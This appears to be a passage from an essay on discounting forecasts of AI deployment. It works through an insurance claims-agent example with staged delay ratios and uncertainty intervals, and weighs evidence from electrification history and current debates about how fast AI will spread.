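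Adding up the delays in overlapping stages can overstate how late a project will be. Suppose an insurer plans an eight-month security review and has its engineers start ten months of work connecting the software at the same time. If the review overruns by three months, it finishes in month 11, and the project finishes only one month late.

The result should be an 80 per cent interval, a range wide enough to contain the outcome about four times in five. It should come with a list, written in advance, of observations that would change it, so that the forecaster can't explain away bad news later.

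### An illustrative example: insurance claims

Suppose a company projects that within 24 months its AI agents will handle half of the claims work at large insurers, cutting the cost of handling claims by 30 per cent. The company allows six months for improving the agents, twelve for integration (both product and permission), and six for rollout.

| Part of the plan | Planned months | Central ratio | Discounted months | Range of ratios | Range in months |
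|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.5–2.0 | 3–12 |
| Integration | 12 | 1.5 | 18 | 1.0–2.25 | 12–27 |
| Rollout | 6 | 2.0 | 12 | 1.0–3.0 | 6–18 |
| Total | 24 | 1.5 | 36 | | |

The central estimate is 36 months, a year later than the company's date. It applies no discount to capability because some past forecasts were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The integration ratio is close to ERAM's, and the top of its range is slightly above the 80th percentile for the FAA's 16 large systems. The rollout ratio is halfway between those for positive train control and the first ERTMS target. It may overstate the delay, because the railways had to fit equipment to thousands of trains and an insurer doesn't.

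The ranges are judgements, and each is meant to leave a 10 per cent chance on either side. If all three stages ran early or late together, the 80 per cent interval for the total would be the sum of the ranges, 21 to 57 months. If their delays were unrelated, some would cancel out. The usual approximation is to square each stage's distance from its central estimate, add the squares and take the square root:

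- late side: √(6² + 9² + 6²) ≈ 12 months, so the interval ends at about 48
- early side: √(3² + 6² + 6²) = 9 months, so it starts at about 27

The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the stages share a budget and some staff but also depend on different people. A reasonable interval is 24 to 53 months, which gives the company about a one in ten chance of meeting its own date.

### Which assumption matters most

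Changing one ratio at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, gives these dates:

| Assumption | Low end of range | High end of range | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 33 months | 42 months | 9 months |
| Integration | 30 months | 45 months | 15 months |
| Rollout | 30 months | 42 months | 12 months |

Integration affects the date most, partly because it is the longest stage. Better information about capability helps much less. If the agents could already do the work, the six-month capability stage would disappear, but the central estimate would still be 30 months.

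The wording of the projection could matter more than any of the ratios. "Half of claims work at large insurers" could mean half on average or half at each insurer. If ten insurers each had an even chance of reaching half within 36 months, and their delays were unrelated, the chance of all ten doing so would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent.

The projected saving should be discounted separately. If agents do half of the work and total costs fall by 30 per cent, that half must have become 60 per cent cheaper. That leaves only 40 per cent of its original cost to pay the AI company, check the agents' decisions and handle customers' appeals. In METR's later, less reliable trial, AI saved developers between a sixth and three-quarters of the time that those in the first trial had expected to save. A fair central guess is half the insurer's projected saving, or 15 per cent, with a range from 5 to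 30 per cent.

Over five years, the insurer loses more from the halved saving than from the delay, assuming for simplicity that it saves nothing until agents handle half of the work.

| | Months of saving within five years | Rate of saving | Total, in months of claims costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's projection | 36 | 30% | 10.8 |
| One year late | 24 | 30% | 7.2 |
| On time, half the saving | 36 | 15% | 5.4 |
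| One year late, half the saving | 24 | 15% | 3.6 |

The discounted projection is worth a third of the original. The delay would have to reach 18 months to reduce the projection's value as much as halving the saving does. An insurer with limited time to question the company should therefore ask how it calculated the 30 per cent saving before asking about the schedule.

Several observations would change the estimate:

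| Observation | Revision |
|---|---|
| The first insurer finishes integration in 12 months | Central date moves to 30 months |
| No insurer has finished integration by month 24 | Central date moves beyond 36 months |
| The second and third insurers need half as long as the first | Lower the rollout ratio towards 1.0 |
| A regulator requires a person to approve every refusal | Cut the saving, and perhaps the share of work |
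| Staff hours per claim hardly fall at the first insurer | Cut the saving sharply |

The list excludes sales figures and the number of pilot projects because an insurer can sign a contract and run a pilot for a year without letting an agent settle any claims.

### A consumer product

Suppose a company plans to add live translation to a phone app that people already have, and expects half of the app's users to try it within six months. The AI model already exists, so there is no capability stage.

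| Part of the plan | Planned months | Ratio | Discounted months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the product | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Legal and app-store checks | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Users trying it | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | 6 | 1.17 | 7.0 |

These ratios are guesses, not percentiles from a reference class, but there are good reasons to keep them low. The company can send the update to every phone itself. Each user can benefit without waiting for anyone else, and the company can withdraw the feature overnight if it fails.

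Even if the projected date needs only a small discount, the projected benefit may need a larger one, because someone who tries live translation once counts towards the target but may never use it again. The permission stage can also be much longer in some countries. A country whose regulator might block the feature should have its own estimate.

### Electric motors and the case for large discounts

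People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite electricity. Factories began using electric motors in the early 1880s, but by 1900 the motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Devine (1983) calculated in *From Shafts to Wires* that the share was about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after the first use in a factory.

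In the factories Devine describes, a steam engine originally turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which was called group drive. Eventually they put a separate motor on each machine.

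The separate motors brought the largest gains. Machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft, so engineers could arrange them in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings. But this meant redesigning the factory, and many owners had a steam-powered one that still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to these serviceable old plants. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929.

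Electricity was not the only cause of that surge. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to raise output per worker even without new motors.

More detailed data also cast doubt on the idea that factories were slow to reorganise. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries across large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, where power was cheap, productivity in energy-intensive industries was pulling ahead of productivity in other industries by 1900. By 1920 the gap had grown about 10 per cent more than in places farther away. Factories near the plants also changed their equipment and mix of workers within ten years of electricity's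 arrival.

When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without using these local differences, they found the familiar long delay. Electricity therefore had quick effects in places that could get it cheaply, even though it was slow to affect the country as a whole. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025), a study of individual manufacturers in North Carolina, also found that those who adopted electricity became more productive than those who didn't, but it attributes delays in adoption partly to missing complementary innovations. Both explanations may be right, since a factory needed both cheap power and machines that could use it.

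For AI, this history is less discouraging than the 45 years suggest, because anyone with an internet connection has roughly the access to AI that a factory near a hydroelectric plant had to electricity. The 45 years also measure how long electrification took, not how far it overran a plan. A plan that allowed 45 years would have needed no discount. The history is a good reason to distrust a plan that allows six months to reorganise an industry, but it doesn't provide a number to multiply those six months by.

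A more recent argument for large discounts applies even if AI is powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They add that identifying such a bottleneck is only the start, because governments might be able to speed up drug testing. If they did, a discount based on today's rules would be too large.

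They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written. If the gap is real, it matters a good deal for claims work. A computer can check that a payment matches a policy's limit, but deciding whether a driver was careless is more open-ended. The test covered only research, though, and newer models could soon do better, so it is a stronger reason to widen the range for the capability stage than to move its date later.

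The slowest forecasts rest on weaker evidence. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and suggests that the whole change could take a century. That fits what many people notice at home, where they may miss changes inside companies. An insurer, for example, could transform its claims department while its customers notice only a faster reply.

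### The case for small discounts

The strongest reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies that spread slowly is that it doesn't need new equipment in every home or factory. It is delivered over existing networks, its price for a given level of performance keeps falling, and more than a billion people already use it. AI can also do some of the integration work itself.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the speed of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals took years to approve specialised prediction tools, but individual doctors meanwhile began asking chatbots about their patients without waiting for the hospital. In one study the group cites, 76 per cent of doctors did so. The group thinks AI fits easily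 into existing work because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

The boldest adopter sets the date only for projected effects that one adopter can cause alone. An AI laboratory, for example, can use its own models for research whether or not banks do the same. But a forecast that half of claims work will move from people to AI depends on adoption by typical large insurers, so one enthusiast isn't enough. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has also avoided the hardest part of integration, letting the software act on the hospital's own systems.

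Existing networks remove a large part of the delay. The FAA had to wait for aircraft owners to fit transmitters, but an AI company can improve its model for every customer on the same day. This justifies a low ratio for delivering the software, but it doesn't shorten the earlier stages, because someone still has to connect the insurer's old databases.

Lower AI prices help a large company much less than they help a consumer or a small firm with no integration to pay for. Suppose an integration project costs $10 million, of which $1 million pays for using the AI. If the price of AI falls by 90 per cent, the project still costs $9.1 million. Cheaper AI can also improve quality. For example, an insurer could have several agents check the same claim.

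A billion users are evidence that people find AI easy to start using, which should shorten training. But the number of users is weak evidence of how much work they give it. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cited found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that time is a poor measure of importance, because an official could get the numbers for a national tariff policy in a single session. That is a fair point about influence, but hours are still the better measure for a projection about the share of work that agents do. The study's figures are, however, now more than two years old.

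The claim that AI will do its own integration could change the estimate most. In the insurance example, suppose that 10 of the 18 discounted months of integration are technical work and the other eight are contracts, approvals and training. If AI makes the technical work four times as fast, integration takes 10 ÷ 4 + 8 = 10.5 months, and the central date moves from 36 months to 28.5. Even if the technical work took no time, the date would still be 26 months unless the insurer also shortened the contracts, approvals and training.

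People could become the limiting factor quite soon, as they already have at Anthropic, where agents spend most of a session waiting for staff. An insurer could let agents approve more of one another's work, but that would return the insurer to the permission stage.

Both camps agree that a break such as rapid self-improvement by AI could make all these calculations obsolete. The AI Futures Project expects this self-improvement to begin between 2027 and 2035, and thinks the resulting systems could overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to simplify rules. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that comparisons with past technologies hold only until some such break, but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Past cases are still the best guide available for a plan of two or three years, but for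 a ten-year plan the interval should extend much further towards early dates.

### Discounting for risks

As with the hospital's support contract, the best date to plan for depends on how bad each mistake would be. For a government that has to write safety rules for claims agents, being late may be far worse than being early. If each month of delay after the agents arrive is nine times as bad as each month of being ready too soon, the government should plan for the 10th percentile, which in the insurance example is month 24, the company's own undiscounted date. An insurer deciding when to stop recruiting claims staff has the opposite problem, because stopping too soon leaves it with claims that nobody can handle. If that mistake is four times as bad as recruiting for too long, the insurer should plan for the 80th percentile, roughly month 47, which is almost two years after the government's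 date even though both use the same forecast.

Some risks skip some of the stages. A fraudster who uses agents to write false claims needs the capability but not a contract, a security review or an insurer's trained staff. In the example, only the range of 3 to 12 months applies to this risk. Using the 36-month estimate instead would leave insurers unprepared for at least two years. Other kinds of misuse also skip stages, as does AI companies' use of new models in their own research, where few outsiders have to agree.

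Discounting too little also causes harm. Companies may dismiss people whose work the agents can't yet take over, and students may avoid a profession that still needs them, as happened after the forecasts about radiology. If a government prepares for a date that keeps moving, people may pay less attention to its next warning. Kapoor and colleagues favour making society more resilient, so it can absorb harm from AI whenever it comes. This makes sense under either forecast. For example, a hospital that can restore its records after a cyberattack benefits even if AI-assisted attacks arrive later than expected.

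### What a late date says about capability

A late deployment doesn't prove that the technology can't do the work. If agents still aren't handling half of claims work after 30 months, they may be inadequate, but the company may also be waiting for approval or still changing its other systems. AT&T still had operators in 1950, even though automatic switching had existed for 61 years.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues instead that slow diffusion is mostly an excuse for missing capabilities. Companies hire people all the time, and a skilled newcomer becomes useful without any reorganisation. On this view, an AI that could learn on the job like a person would be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files and messages in minutes and share what it learned with other copies.

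Patel's argument is strong against the claim that an AI can already do everything a human employee can do. It would be very strange for companies to ignore such a system for years if it were reasonably priced. The argument is much weaker when applied to a system that can do only part of a job, because the company then has to decide who does the rest and who checks the result. An agent, however capable, also doesn't fit into employment law, insurance and management habits the way a new employee does, because these were developed for people.

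Looking at users who don't need anyone's permission to use agents can separate the two explanations. If self-employed loss adjusters, who assess damage for insurers, give agents most of their paperwork while large insurers don't use agents at all, the delay is probably in the insurers' approvals and systems. If the adjusters try agents and go back to doing the paperwork themselves, the agents probably aren't good enough yet.
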